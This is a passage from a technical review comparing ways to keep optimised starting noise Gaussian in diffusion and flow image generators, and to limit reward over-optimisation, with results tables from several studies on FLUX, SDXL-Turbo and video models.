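| KL of mean and variance | <0.001 | ∞ | 0.32 | 0 | <0.001 | <0.001 |
| Kurtosis | 0.001 | undefined | 0.001 | 4 | 0.14 | 3 × 10⁸ |
| Moments and spectrum, shuffled | 2.3 | 22.9 | 11.3 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
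| Entropy: single entries | <0.02 | 1.9 | 0.3 | 1.7 | <0.02 | 2.4 |
| Entropy: neighbouring pairs | <0.02 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 3.5 | 0.15 | 4.2 |
| Entropy: single entries, quarter size | <0.02 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Three-term: length | 0.5 | 16,384 | 4,096 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Three-term: block covariance | 0.017 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 15 |
| Three-term: frequency bands | 0.007 | 0 | <0.001 | 15 | 3.8 | 0 |

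The entropy values assume the paper's usual rule for bump width, and the three-term values assume 16 equal frequency bands and blocks of 16. The three-term rows omit the weights.

Only the entropy penalty and the three-term penalty clearly flag all five faulty vectors, and each needs several of its parts to do so. The wave barely changes the distribution of single entries at full size, but it dominates at quarter size. All but one of the spike's entries are zero, yet it has the right length and a perfectly flat spectrum, because a single spike contains every frequency equally. The moment-and-spectrum penalty gives it 3.1, not far above the 2.3 of genuine noise. Li's experiment with isolated extreme values suggests that such faults matter in practice.

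In a similar experiment with a real picture, *What Is It Like to Be a Noise* mixed the compressed image of a cake with 50 per cent noise and applied each penalty separately for 5,000 steps, with a learning rate tuned for each. The quarter-size divergence started at 1.29. With the norm and KL penalties, it ended at 1.33. A penalty from the image-editing method Pix2Pix-Zero, which combines the KL penalty with a check of correlations between positions, reduced it to 0.10. Hwang and colleagues' penalty reduced it to 0.014 and the entropy penalty to 0.006. A random sample has a divergence of 0.015. The comparison favours the entropy penalty, because this divergence is part of what it minimises.

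In this experiment the entropy penalty made the noise more regular than a random draw. Seo and colleagues' results show the same effect. In a small model of a driving car, unevenness between frequency bands averaged 0.03 in ordinary noise but 0.00 after optimisation with all three terms. A random draw has a slightly uneven histogram and spectrum, and these penalties keep reducing the unevenness until it is gone. Probability regularisation avoids most of this because its covariance term is flat across the normal range. None of these experiments isolates the effect of excessive regularity on the images.

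### Shuffling and spatial patterns

Hwang and colleagues shuffle the noise before measuring its spectrum. They reason that independent entries should look random in any order, so a penalty should not depend on their order. This is true of genuine noise, but the denoiser always receives the grid in its original order.

The shuffle lowers their penalty for the checkerboard from about 21.7 to 2.3, the same as for a random draw. This happens to any vector with the right mean and variance, because a random shuffle makes its expected power equal at every frequency except zero. Averaged over shuffles, the spectral term therefore adds little to a check of the mean and length.

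Shuffled covariances, as used in probability regularisation, have the same weakness. Seo and colleagues added the unshuffled spectrum because their block covariance doesn't rule out spatial patterns. When they removed the spectral term in the driving model, the covariance error fell to 0.00, below the 0.02 of ordinary noise, but unevenness between frequency bands rose to 0.11.

Yet in the FLUX experiment, Hwang and colleagues' penalty turned the checkerboard into something that looked like noise and produced a clean image. The most likely explanation is that the shuffles are random. Each new order pushes equal entries differently, which breaks up the pattern, while the moment terms hold the overall mean and length in place. Over many steps, each entry accumulates small, nearly random changes. Probability regularisation also shuffles, but its gradient is often zero once the mean and covariance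 look ordinary, which would explain why some of the checkerboard was still visible after the same test.

*What Is It Like to Be a Noise* supports this explanation. Its experiments varied the learning rate and measured how much the noise was still changing at the end. Hwang and colleagues' penalty gave its best results at a learning rate of 0.1, where the noise was still changing, and the paper attributes the penalty's success partly to randomness in the optimiser. This evidence isn't conclusive, because it comes from a paper on a competing method and relies on a reimplementation based on the published description. If this explanation is right, the penalty works partly by adding fresh noise, and its value at any one moment is a poor indicator of whether a pattern remains.

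The entropy penalty doesn't shuffle, so it gives the same result every time and responds directly to neighbouring pixels. But someone has to decide in advance which pixels to compare.

### Long-range structure

At quarter size, each pixel summarises a 4 × 4 square, so a neighbouring pair spans at most 8 pixels of the original grid, which is 64 wide. The coarser copies amplify broad areas of light and dark, but no term directly compares distant parts of the grid.

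*What Is It Like to Be a Noise* reports a failure of this kind. The test started from the compressed form of a bat image, with no noise added, and minimised the entropy penalty. Large-scale structure remained, and the model produced a degraded image when it used the result as noise for the prompt "A photo of a house". According to the paper, noise in practical use is rarely so far from random. In the paper's other tests, the penalty generally worked well when the input contained at least 25 per cent noise, and less well on rigid patterns such as checkerboards.

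Exact repetition is harder still to detect. Tang and colleagues' vector of four identical quarters produced a poor image. In the usual storage order for Stable Diffusion, each quarter is one 64 × 64 layer, so the vector is one random layer repeated four times. Each layer has ordinary values, unrelated neighbouring values and an ordinary spectrum. The entropy penalty compares positions within a layer, and the three-term penalty computes a separate spectrum for each layer. The copies barely affect the shuffled penalties either. Every penalty in the table would therefore give this vector a value that a random draw could easily have.

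## How well do the penalties work in experiments?

A researcher chose the faults in those test vectors, but in noise optimisation the reward's gradient determines which faults appear, so a real test of a penalty requires an optimisation run. Three groups have run such tests on image generators and one on video models. They mostly checked the results with held-out rewards, which are scoring models that the optimiser does not use.

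### Black animals and white animals

Tang and colleagues first tested rewards that contradict the prompt, as in the black duck example. They asked Stable Diffusion v1.5 for a black animal, chosen at random from a list, while optimising brightness, and for a white animal while optimising darkness. They ran the search from 1,000 random seeds, with and without probability regularisation. They checked the results with the CLIP score and an image-text matching score from a multimodal language model.

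The penalty slowed the rise in reward slightly and kept both checks clearly higher throughout the run. The indicator $P(z)$ tended to fall when the checks fell. On the toy ring, $P(z)$ was high for samples inside the ring and close to zero for those that optimisation had pushed outside.

The penalty could preserve details such as colour simply by slowing the search, so the fairest comparison is between images with the same reward. Tang and colleagues show two such pairs, in which the penalty preserved the colour of a black rabbit and a white chicken. These are selected examples, but the reward curves differed only slightly while the checks differed much more, so slower progress probably explains little of the benefit.

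On the white animals, a larger penalty weight $\gamma$ protected the CLIP score better but slowed the search. Once there were enough shuffles per step, adding more made little difference. This fits the earlier calculation that shuffled pairs contain little information beyond the mean and length, since every shuffle then measures much the same thing.

### Learned rewards

Tang and colleagues also optimised the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore one at a time, using the other two as held-out rewards. As in the run with the black duck, the noise moved away from an ordinary draw more slowly than it did with brightness, and the penalty made much less difference. When they optimised the Aesthetic Score, the penalty stopped HPSv2 and PickScore from declining without noticeably slowing the search.

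Their main table shows how the optimised reward grows with computing time:

| Method | Time | Aesthetic Score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 2 seconds | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| Noise optimisation with the penalty | 1 minute | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| Noise optimisation with the penalty | 3 minutes | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| Noise optimisation with the penalty | 5 minutes | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |
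| Best of many random draws | 10 minutes | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| Retraining by reinforcement learning (DDPO) | about 56 hours | 7.18 | 0.287 | not given |
| Retraining with reward gradients (AlignProp) | about 12 hours | 8.94 | 0.330 | not given |

Retraining is done only once, whereas noise optimisation has to start again for every image. Tang and colleagues took the retraining scores from the original papers, so the conditions may differ. Noise optimisation is faster with fewer denoising steps. With 20 steps instead of 50, it reached an Aesthetic Score of 6.77 within one minute.

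The table has no row for noise optimisation without the penalty, so it measures the effect of the search but not the benefit of the penalty. It can still give a rough estimate of how unusual the optimised images are. Ten minutes is enough to generate about 300 random images. If the scores were roughly Gaussian, the best of 300 would lie about 2.9 standard deviations above the average, which makes one standard deviation about 0.4 points. A score of 8.59 is then about eight standard deviations above the average, and random noise would reach it less than once in $10^{14}$ draws. Penalised noise can therefore have an ordinary mean and covariance and still produce an image with an extremely rare score.

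### FLUX at equal reward

Hwang and colleagues compared five penalties on FLUX, run as a one-step generator. They optimised the Aesthetic Score on a standard set of animal prompts for 500 gradient steps and scored the images every 100 steps. The held-out rewards were ImageReward and HPSv2. They rescaled each penalty's gradient to match the size of the reward's gradient and gave every penalty the same coefficient.

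Because they published the scores at every checkpoint, we can compare the penalties at nearly the same Aesthetic Score:

| Penalty | Steps | Aesthetic Score | ImageReward | HPSv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 0 | 5.99 | 0.830 | 0.2958 |
| None | 500 | 8.11 | 0.346 | 0.2641 |
| KL of mean and variance | 500 | 8.14 | 0.423 | 0.2735 |
| Probability regularisation | 500 | 8.08 | 0.638 | 0.2833 |
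| Norm | 500 | 8.15 | 0.775 | 0.2883 |
| Kurtosis | 500 | 8.05 | 0.804 | 0.2920 |
| Moments and spectrum | 400 | 8.11 | 0.824 | 0.2934 |

Without a penalty, ImageReward fell by more than half. Probability regularisation prevented about 60 per cent of that loss, and Hwang and colleagues' penalty on moments and spectrum prevented nearly all of it. Optimisation with their penalty also reached this reward 100 steps, or about two minutes, sooner. They attribute the speed to steadier gradients near ordinary Gaussian noise. HPSv2 was still below its starting value in every case.

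The moment-and-spectrum penalty worked better than stopping early would have. With the penalty, the Aesthetic Score was 8.44 and ImageReward was 0.840 after 500 steps. Without a penalty, the Aesthetic Score was 6.39 after 100 steps, and ImageReward had already dropped to 0.399. This is the best evidence in any of the image studies that a penalty does more than slow the search down.

The order of the other penalties is harder to explain. Here, probability regularisation protected ImageReward less well than the norm and kurtosis penalties did, although it had removed more of the pattern in the checkerboard test on the same model. The block length may have contributed, since Hwang and colleagues used blocks of length 4, the default in the method's published code, while Tang and colleagues' paper recommends 2. The rescaling may have mattered more. Probability regularisation is supposed to leave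 ordinary noise almost unchanged, but rescaling brings even a very weak gradient up to full size.

Comparing the KL and norm penalties suggests that rescaling the gradients affects the results. The two formulas are nearly the same apart from how they treat the mean, yet the KL penalty finished with an ImageReward score of 0.423 and the norm penalty with 0.775. Once the gradients are rescaled, only their directions matter. For noise of ordinary length, the KL gradient mostly shifts all the entries together to correct a tiny error in the mean, while the norm gradient always points along the noise vector. In a later experiment that multiplied each penalty by a fixed factor instead, the two performed almost identically.

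In Hwang and colleagues' table, the norm penalty had a slightly higher ImageReward than their method after 200 and 300 steps, although they write that their method had the highest scores at every checkpoint. The table gives no margins of error, so small differences such as 0.824 against 0.804 may be due to chance.

They also optimised PickScore on 60 prompts about shapes, textures and spatial relations. Both held-out rewards rose even without a penalty, and ImageReward went from 0.483 to 0.520. PickScore and the held-out rewards all measure agreement with the prompt and image quality, so there was little over-optimisation to prevent. Probability regularisation after 500 steps and the moment-and-spectrum penalty after 400 had the same PickScore, 25.14 on the scale used above. At that score, probability regularisation had the higher ImageReward (0.606 against 0.563), and the moment-and-spectrum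 penalty had the higher HPSv2 (0.3001 against 0.2936).

### SDXL-Turbo and SD-Turbo

*What Is It Like to Be a Noise* tests its entropy penalty on two other one-step generators, SDXL-Turbo and SD-Turbo. For each of 45 animals, the experiment generates four images and takes 200 gradient steps on the Aesthetic Score, with four other rewards held out. The comparison includes ReNoise but not probability regularisation. ReNoise is an image-editing method whose penalty combines a check of correlations between positions with a KL check on small patches.

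These are the results for SDXL-Turbo with prompts of the form "A photo of a cat", ordered by the final Aesthetic Score:

| Penalty | Aesthetic Score | CLIP | HPSv2 | ImageReward | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 5.44 | 25.00 | 0.292 | 0.822 | 22.54 |
| None | 7.98 | 19.68 | 0.209 | −0.950 | 18.60 |
| Pix2Pix-Zero | 7.03 | 20.97 | 0.244 | 0.071 | 19.45 |
| Norm | 6.63 | 21.80 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 19.81 |
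| KL of mean and variance | 6.59 | 22.24 | 0.255 | 0.272 | 19.94 |
| Entropy | 6.48 | 24.57 | 0.288 | 0.826 | 21.63 |
| Moments and spectrum | 5.86 | 25.02 | 0.277 | 0.729 | 21.38 |
| ReNoise | 5.81 | 23.29 | 0.257 | 0.248 | 20.39 |

The norm, KL and entropy penalties ended with similar Aesthetic Scores, so we can compare them fairly. The entropy penalty did much better than the other two on all four held-out rewards. The moment-and-spectrum penalty likewise beat ReNoise at a similar reward. We can't compare the entropy penalty fairly with the moment-and-spectrum penalty, because their final rewards differ by 0.6 points and the paper reports only the final results of each run. The paper's supplement describes the two as performing about equally well.

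PickScore ended below its starting value under every penalty, on both models, with two wordings of the prompt, and in a second experiment with brightness. With the entropy penalty, it fell from 22.54 to 21.63, which by the formula for pairwise comparisons corresponds to a 71 per cent chance that a person would prefer the original image. Without a penalty, the chance is 98 per cent. By this measure, the entropy penalty prevents most of the damage but not all of it.

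The norm penalty did far worse on SDXL-Turbo than on FLUX. On FLUX, ImageReward fell by 0.05 for a gain of 2.2 points in the Aesthetic Score, whereas on SDXL-Turbo it fell by 0.63 for a gain of 1.2. The two experiments differ in the model, the optimiser and the scaling of the gradients, so it isn't clear which difference is responsible, and a ranking from one set-up may not hold in another.

The second experiment used prompts for white animals while optimising for darker images, with four images for each of 12 animals. On SDXL-Turbo, the average pixel value started at 0.504 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without a penalty it fell to 0.021, which is almost black, and with the KL and norm penalties it fell even further. It fell to 0.228 with the moment-and-spectrum penalty and 0.270 with the entropy penalty. ImageReward started at 1.179 and dropped to 0.925 with the moment-and-spectrum penalty and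 1.038 with the entropy penalty, so the entropy penalty darkened the images slightly less but preserved more of the ImageReward.

On SD-Turbo, the entropy penalty had the best ImageReward, HPSv2 and PickScore of all the penalties, but the average pixel value only moved from 0.499 to 0.481. A penalty strong enough to stop the noise from changing would keep every held-out reward at its starting value, so good scores are little evidence that a penalty works when the image has hardly changed.

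The supplement also reports a test without any reward, in which each penalty was minimised on structured inputs and the resulting noise was given to Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A photo of a corgi". With the ReNoise penalty, the images were sometimes very good even though the noise had a spectrum that was far from flat. The supplement suggests that diffusion models may tolerate unusual low frequencies, but Li's experiment with smooth waves suggests the opposite. The effect of a given fault in the noise probably depends on the model and the exact pattern, so image quality is hard to predict from noise statistics alone.

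### Steering video models

Seo and colleagues instead used noise optimisation to find ways a robot's or car's plan could fail. Their video models predict what the machine's cameras will see after a planned series of actions. Their method, StressDream, searches for noise that makes the predicted video show an accident or a failed task, so that a planner can avoid actions that might end badly. The search is only useful if the failures it finds could really happen.

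The first test used a simulated car whose steering randomly reverses 20 per cent of the time. Simulating the car's true behaviour showed which of 5,000 action sequences could lead into a forbidden circle. With all three penalties, the search found most of the real dangers and raised few false alarms. Without the penalties, it often predicted failures for safe sequences. This is the most direct test of plausibility in any of the studies, because it compares the predictions with known facts instead of another model's output.

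Seo and colleagues also measured how unfamiliar the generated images were. They trained a second network to carry real images from this simulation towards Gaussian noise, applied it in a single step to each generated image, and took the squared length of the result. Ordinary images scored 167. The score rose to 697 without penalties but only to 172 with all three. Removing only the length term gave 206, and removing only the covariance term gave 187.

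Removing the spectral term made the noise spectrum much less even but had almost no effect on this score, which remained at 172. For this small model, with 1,024 noise numbers, the term apparently evened out the spectrum without improving the images.

The score in effect measures the second network's error, not a true density. For the single step that Seo and colleagues use, the input contains no information about the noise the network has to predict, so a perfectly trained network would predict the average noise, which is zero, for every familiar image. The network's errors tend to grow on unfamiliar images, so a rise from 167 to 697 is still strong evidence of a problem, but small differences are hard to interpret.

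The next test used Vista, a video model for driving. Seo and colleagues steered it towards events such as a pedestrian crossing the road and judged the videos with a separate evaluation model. Removing the penalties lowered the quality of the videos and how well they matched the requested event.

Seo and colleagues limit each update to a length of 1, so 20 updates can move the noise by only about 20 units, or 2 per cent of its length of 960. By contrast, 50 steps of Adam at Tang and colleagues' learning rate can move the noise by up to half its length. The Vista results therefore provide little evidence of how well the penalties would work in a longer search.

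Seo and colleagues tried to steer the original version of Vista towards collisions, which its training data did not include, and the search failed. It succeeded with a version trained on collisions. They take this as a sign that steering stays within what the model has learned. However, the penalties may not be the reason, because a model trained without collisions might be unable to produce one from any noise.

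The most practical results come from robot arms. The video model predicted 54 of 100 recorded failures, such as spilled coffee beans, without steering and 94 with it. Because every recording was a failure, this test can't measure false alarms, and a method that always predicted failure would have scored 100 per cent. Seo and colleagues then retrained a robot's control network, giving less weight to demonstrations that failed in the steered videos. The robot succeeded in 71 per cent of attempts, compared with 39 per cent when they weighted all demonstrations equally. With 20 attempts at each of six tasks, this difference is too large to be chance. But the whole system contributed to it, including the model that scores the videos, and they made no comparison without the penalties.

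### What held-out rewards can miss

The image studies rely on held-out rewards to show that optimisation has not damaged the pictures. These checks are not fully independent, because the Aesthetic Score, HPSv2 and PickScore all build on CLIP, and a pattern that distorts CLIP's output may distort all three scores. In Tang and colleagues' experiment with learned rewards, the optimised reward and the two held-out rewards were all based on CLIP. ImageReward is a somewhat better check because it builds on BLIP, although its training data also consists of people's choices between generated images.

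A fall in a held-out reward is strong evidence of damage, since lowering it was not part of the objective. A stable held-out reward is weaker evidence that the image is fine, because HPSv2 and ImageReward often miss visible defects, as Hong and colleagues showed with image pairs. An optimiser could add an extra leg to an animal without changing either score much.

The CLIP score measures only how well an image matches its prompt, so it is a good check for the experiments with contradictory colours, where failure means not matching the prompt, but a poor check of realism. On SDXL-Turbo, the moment-and-spectrum penalty left the CLIP score slightly above its starting value while HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore all fell.

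None of the three image studies asked people to rate the optimised pictures. Human ratings would be the most direct way to find out whether images with a higher Aesthetic Score but a lower PickScore are better or worse overall.

### Tuned weights and rival methods

Every method needs a weight to balance the penalty against the reward, and the best value depends on both the model and the reward. Seo and colleagues set the covariance term's weight to 0.5 for the simulated car, 10 for driving and 0.1 for robot arms. *What Is It Like to Be a Noise* includes an experiment that searches for noise resembling a target picture. In one example, the reward's relative weight was useful only between 50 and 75, and this range changed with the target.

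Tuning the penalty weight also weakens the checks for over-optimisation. If researchers choose a weight because it gives good CLIP scores, the CLIP scores in the final results are good partly because of that choice. A user with a new reward would have to repeat the tuning and might not have a reliable check to guide it.

A further weakness of the comparisons between methods is that the researchers who proposed a penalty also ran the competing methods. Both image comparisons rescaled the gradients to treat the methods equally, but equal gradients don't guarantee equal strength over a whole run. In Hwang and colleagues' own experiment, for example, the Aesthetic Score rose by 2.46 points with their moment-and-spectrum penalty. *What Is It Like to Be a Noise* reimplemented the penalty from the published description, and on SDXL-Turbo the score rose by only 0.42. When the prompt was "A cat" instead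 of "A photo of a cat", the score ended 0.25 points lower than it started. At that setting the penalty outweighed the reward, so the result is little evidence of how the penalty would perform with a suitable weight.

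## Is it better to constrain the search than to penalise it?

A penalty only competes with the reward. The search comes to rest where the two gradients balance,

$$\nabla_z\, r(M(z)) = \lambda\,\nabla_z \mathcal L(z),$$

where $\mathcal L$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ its weight. Suppose the penalty is the squared distance from the shell and the reward pushes the noise outwards with force $g$. The search then stops $g/(2\lambda)$ beyond the shell, so a reward twice as steep doubles the departure. Penalties built from absolute values give way more abruptly. The gradient of $|\mu|$, the size of the mean, has length $1/\sqrt d$ however far the mean has drifted. On FLUX, with its 65,536 numbers, a reward that pulls all the entries the same way with a force above $\lambda/256$ can raise the mean until the reward itself levels off.

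Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, tested four penalty weights while optimising the Aesthetic Score on FLUX for 200 steps. With probability regularisation, raising the weight from 0.5 to 4 lifted HPSv2 from 0.261 to 0.298, slightly above its starting value of 0.296. The Aesthetic Score stayed close to 7 throughout, so the lower weight damaged the images without any gain in reward. The largest weight also preserved the held-out rewards best for the two other penalties they tried, and a still larger one might have done better.

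### Projecting the gradient

Hwang and Sung propose to drop the penalty and change the direction of each step instead. They define a set $\mathcal G$ of vectors that resemble white noise, meaning noise with equal power at all frequencies, and replace the reward gradient with the nearest member of that set:

$$z \leftarrow \mathrm{Adam}\big(z,\ \mathrm{Proj}_{\mathcal G}(\nabla_z r(M(z)))\big).$$

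To define the set, they apply a Fourier transform to the vector. Half of the resulting coefficients mirror the other half, so a vector of $N$ real numbers has $N/2$ independent complex coefficients $y_j$, once the two coefficients that are always real have been merged into one. For Gaussian noise, the magnitude $|y_j|$ has mean $\sqrt\pi/2 \approx 0.886$ and mean square 1. The set contains the vectors that match both averages exactly in every block of 16 neighbouring coefficients:

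$$\sum_{j\in\text{block}} |y_j| = 8\sqrt\pi \approx 14.18, \qquad \sum_{j\in\text{block}} |y_j|^2 = 16 .$$

These sums are the block's ℓ1 norm and its squared ℓ2 norm. FLUX has 2,048 blocks with two equations each, and these 4,096 equations leave the noise free to vary in 61,440 dimensions.

The nearest member of the set has a simple formula. The phase of each coefficient, which fixes where the peaks of its wave fall, stays the same. The magnitudes in a block shift and stretch until their mean and standard deviation are right:

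$$s_j = 0.886 + 0.463\,\frac{|y_j|-m}{\sigma},$$

where $m$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the block's 16 original magnitudes. If this would make some magnitudes negative, the algorithm sets the smallest ones to zero and recomputes the shift and scale for the rest. Sorting the block shows how many to set to zero, so no iteration is necessary, and the projection takes only 0.04 per cent of the running time on FLUX. The moment-and-spectrum penalty has no such shortcut, and reaching its minimum takes hundreds of gradient steps.

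A small enough plain step along the projected gradient still raises the reward, because its phases agree with those of the original gradient and their inner product, $2\sum_j |y_j|\,s_j$, is therefore positive. Adam then adds momentum and rescales each entry, so the step actually taken is not exactly in the set.

### What the set admits

No random noise draw satisfies the equations exactly, because the squared sum of a block is 16, give or take 4. But the draws lie close to the set of points that do. Across a million draws for FLUX, the cosine between a draw and its projection onto that set was always at least 0.988.

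The equations exclude some vectors that passed every earlier penalty. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a block can satisfy both sums only if at least 13 of its 16 coefficients are nonzero. A vector made of four identical quarters has nonzero coefficients at only every fourth frequency, so the equations exclude it. This works because Hwang and Sung transform the numbers in their original order, without the shuffling that weakens the moment-and-spectrum penalty.

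However, a hard constraint guarantees only the statistics written into it, and the equations here do not restrict the phases. If the magnitudes satisfy the equations and the phases line up so that all the waves peak at the same place, the vector for FLUX has one entry of about 227 and weak noise everywhere else. This vector belongs to the constraint set, although no random draw would look like it.

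### Results on FLUX

In their method section, Hwang and Sung project only the gradient, but in their experiments they project both the gradient and the noise vector at every step. Projecting the vector matters because a sum of noise-like steps can still grow too long. At their learning rate of 0.02, 200 steps could move each number in the vector by about 4.

Their main test optimised each of four rewards in turn, the Aesthetic Score, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward, and used the other three as checks. For every reward, the projected search climbed higher than the penalised searches without a significant loss in the held-out rewards. These are the Aesthetic Score results after 200 steps, with PickScore multiplied by 100 as before:

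| Method | Aesthetic Score | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimisation | 5.99 | 21.92 | 0.296 | 0.830 |
| No penalty | 7.01 | 21.29 | 0.268 | 0.408 |
| Probability regularisation | 7.02 | 21.83 | 0.286 | 0.700 |
| Moments and spectrum | 7.13 | 21.95 | 0.292 | 0.754 |
| Gradient projected | 8.65 | 21.76 | 0.289 | 0.768 |
| Gradient and noise projected | 8.91 | 22.03 | 0.299 | 0.855 |

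Projecting the gradient alone produced most of the gain in reward, but all three held-out rewards ended below their starting values. When Hwang and Sung also projected the noise, all three ended above their starting values. Their table has no row for projecting the noise alone, so it doesn't show how much that step would protect an ordinary gradient search.

After 60 steps the full method had an Aesthetic Score of 7.12, which took 69.7 seconds. The moment-and-spectrum penalty needed 200 steps and 235.5 seconds to reach 7.13, so the projected search took 30 per cent of the time. The saving doesn't come from lifting a penalty that held the search back, because the search without any penalty was just as slow. (The penalty's score is 7.13 in this comparison but 6.93 at the same weight in the test of different weights. Hwang and Sung took some results from the earlier paper on that penalty, which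 may explain the gap.)

The projected search is less clearly better than a well-tuned penalty at protecting the images. At weight 4, probability regularisation ended with the same PickScore as the full method, 22.03, and nearly the same HPSv2, although its Aesthetic Score was only 6.99. In the earlier FLUX experiment, which began from the same scores, the moment-and-spectrum penalty reached an Aesthetic Score of 8.44 and an ImageReward of 0.840 after 500 steps. The projected search did slightly better on both in 200 steps. Its main advantages are speed and having one fewer setting to tune.

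Constraining the search still requires choosing a block length. Blocks of 8, 16 and 32 gave similar results, and 32 had the highest Aesthetic Score, 9.08. A single block of 32,768 coefficients fixes only the two overall sums, so one frequency can reach a magnitude of 85. HPSv2 then fell to 0.262, lower than with no penalty. The benefit therefore depends on how tightly the set describes noise, and a loose constraint can protect the images less well than a good penalty.

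Constraining the search also achieved higher target rewards than penalising it in other settings. On 1,000 prompts with PickScore as the target, it raised the score from 22.70 to 26.60, compared with 24.44 for probability regularisation. On SANA-Sprint, another one-step generator, it reached an Aesthetic Score of 8.16, compared with 7.61 for the best penalty, and its held-out rewards were close to those of the penalised searches.

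### Keeping the best of n draws

A search can also avoid using the reward gradient. Best-of-$n$ sampling draws $n$ noise vectors, generates an image from each and keeps the image with the highest reward. It needs no Gaussianity penalty, and the reward need not be differentiable.

How far this moves the distribution of images has an exact answer. For an image $x$, let $u$ be the fraction of ordinary images that score lower, and assume there are no ties. Any of the $n$ draws could be the winner, and the other $n-1$ all score lower with probability $u^{n-1}$. The winner's density is therefore

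$$p_n(x) = n\,u^{n-1}\,p_{\text{base}}(x).$$

The KL divergence is the average of $\log n + (n-1)\log u$ over winners. For a winner, $u$ is the largest of $n$ uniform random numbers, and the average of its logarithm is

$$\int_0^1 n\,u^{n-1}\log u\;du = -\frac1n .$$

Hence

$$\mathrm{KL}(p_n\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For $n = 50$ this is $3.91 - 0.98 = 2.93$ nats. Ties can only lower the divergence, so in general the formula is an upper bound, and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) lists it as one. The paper also bounds the divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{base}}\,\|\,p_n)$, by $n - 1 - \log n$, which is 45 nats for $n = 50$. This is much larger because low-scoring images almost never appear in the output.

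Repeats matter for language models, where two draws can give the same text. A text of probability $\varepsilon$ appears among $n$ draws with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$ and cannot win more often than that. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives from this a bound on the divergence, the average over winners of

$$\log\frac{1-(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\varepsilon}.$$

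If the model nearly always writes the same text, the bound is close to zero, since there is little to choose from. For very rare texts, the bound approaches $\log n$, which is too high by $(n-1)/n$.

This safety requires many samples. Reaching a divergence of 10 nats takes about 60,000 draws, and reaching 20 nats takes more than a billion. On FLUX, Hwang and Sung found that the best of 60 draws had an average Aesthetic Score of 6.53, and the best of 200 only 6.65. The projected search scored 8.91. By the same rough Gaussian estimate as for Stable Diffusion, that is about 12 standard deviations above the average, and fewer than one draw in $10^{30}$ would reach it.

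### Searching near good draws

Between these extremes lie searches that perturb the best noise found so far. Some perturbations preserve the Gaussian distribution exactly. If $z$ and $w$ are independent draws and $\tau$ lies between 0 and 1, then

$$z' = \tau z + \sqrt{1-\tau^2}\;w$$

is also a genuine draw. Only the selection between rounds introduces a bias, but this bias can become much larger than in best-of-$n$. Suppose that a search picks the best of 20 candidates, perturbs it in 20 ways, and continues for 20 rounds. It generates 400 images, and its final noise lies at the end of one of $20^{20}$ possible paths. Each path, fixed in advance, ends in a Gaussian draw, so the search can make an outcome up to $20^{20}$, or about $10^{26}$, times as likely as it was. With the best of 400 independent draws, the limit is 400. These limits are ceilings rather than estimates, but they explain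 how a local search can get more reward from the same number of images, and why it gives a weaker guarantee.

Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a perturbation of this kind in *Guided Trajectory Optimization with Sparse Scaling for Test-Time Diffusion*. With $\tau = 0.9$, it turns the noise by about 26 degrees and keeps its norm exactly. After scoring three neighbours, they combine the directions, weighted by how much each raised the reward, and tilt the next candidates towards the combined direction. The tilted candidates have the right norm but are no longer random draws.

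With FLUX and a budget equal to 20 full images, Dai and colleagues optimised ImageReward and reached 1.47, compared with 1.32 for best-of-$n$. GenEval, a held-out test of whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear, rose from 0.652 to 0.754, compared with 0.710 for best-of-$n$. The full method also adjusts the noise at later denoising steps, and adjusting only the starting noise gave 1.42 on ImageReward and 0.741 on GenEval. Twenty volunteers also chose which image best matched the prompt. Of 400 choices among four methods, 40 per cent went to Dai and colleagues' method and 21 per cent to best-of-$n$. A search this short leaves little room for over-optimisation, and the volunteers were asked about the match to the prompt rather than realism.

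Schweiger, Cremers and Ram (2026), in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models*, search around several good noise vectors at once. Their method uses a fifth of its budget on random draws and makes the best 15 the centres of cubes with side $\ell$. It proposes new noise by adding random offsets to a random share $p$ of a centre's entries, staying within the cube. A cube's side grows by half after three improvements in a row and shrinks after three failures. Every round, the centres move to the best 15 vectors found so far.

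Adding offsets makes the noise vector longer. An offset drawn uniformly from a cube of side $\ell$ has variance $\ell^2/12$ in each entry, so changing a fraction $p$ of the entries raises the mean square from 1 to about $1 + p\,\ell^2/12$. Schweiger and colleagues saw visible noise in the images once $\ell$ passed about 1.6, which would make the vector 10 per cent too long if every entry changed. When they changed only 5 per cent of the entries, the images stayed coherent up to $\ell = 6.4$, where the vector is 8 per cent too long. The printed algorithm does not correct the length, but an appendix mentions that searches of this kind rescale their candidates to the usual norm. Rescaling does not control the noise's other statistics, which still depend on chance and selection.

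On Stable Diffusion v1.5, each search generated 400 images per prompt:

| Method | ImageReward | HPSv2 | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | −0.16 | 0.246 | 2.5 |
| Best of 400 | 1.44 | 0.302 | 208 |
| Perturbing the single best draw | 1.50 | 0.313 | 215 |
| Trust regions, fixed size | 1.60 | 0.318 | 227 |
| Trust regions, adaptive size | 1.62 | 0.322 | 227 |

Each column of scores comes from a separate run that optimised the reward it reports, so the table contains no held-out check. On the larger SDXL-Lightning, a standard evolutionary algorithm did slightly better than the trust regions. OC-Flow, a gradient method in the same comparison, reached an ImageReward of only 0.42. This may not contradict Hwang and Sung, whose penalised gradient searches all beat the best of 200 draws, because OC-Flow had 15 optimisation steps through a 50-step sampler, whereas Hwang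 and Sung took 200 through a one-step generator.

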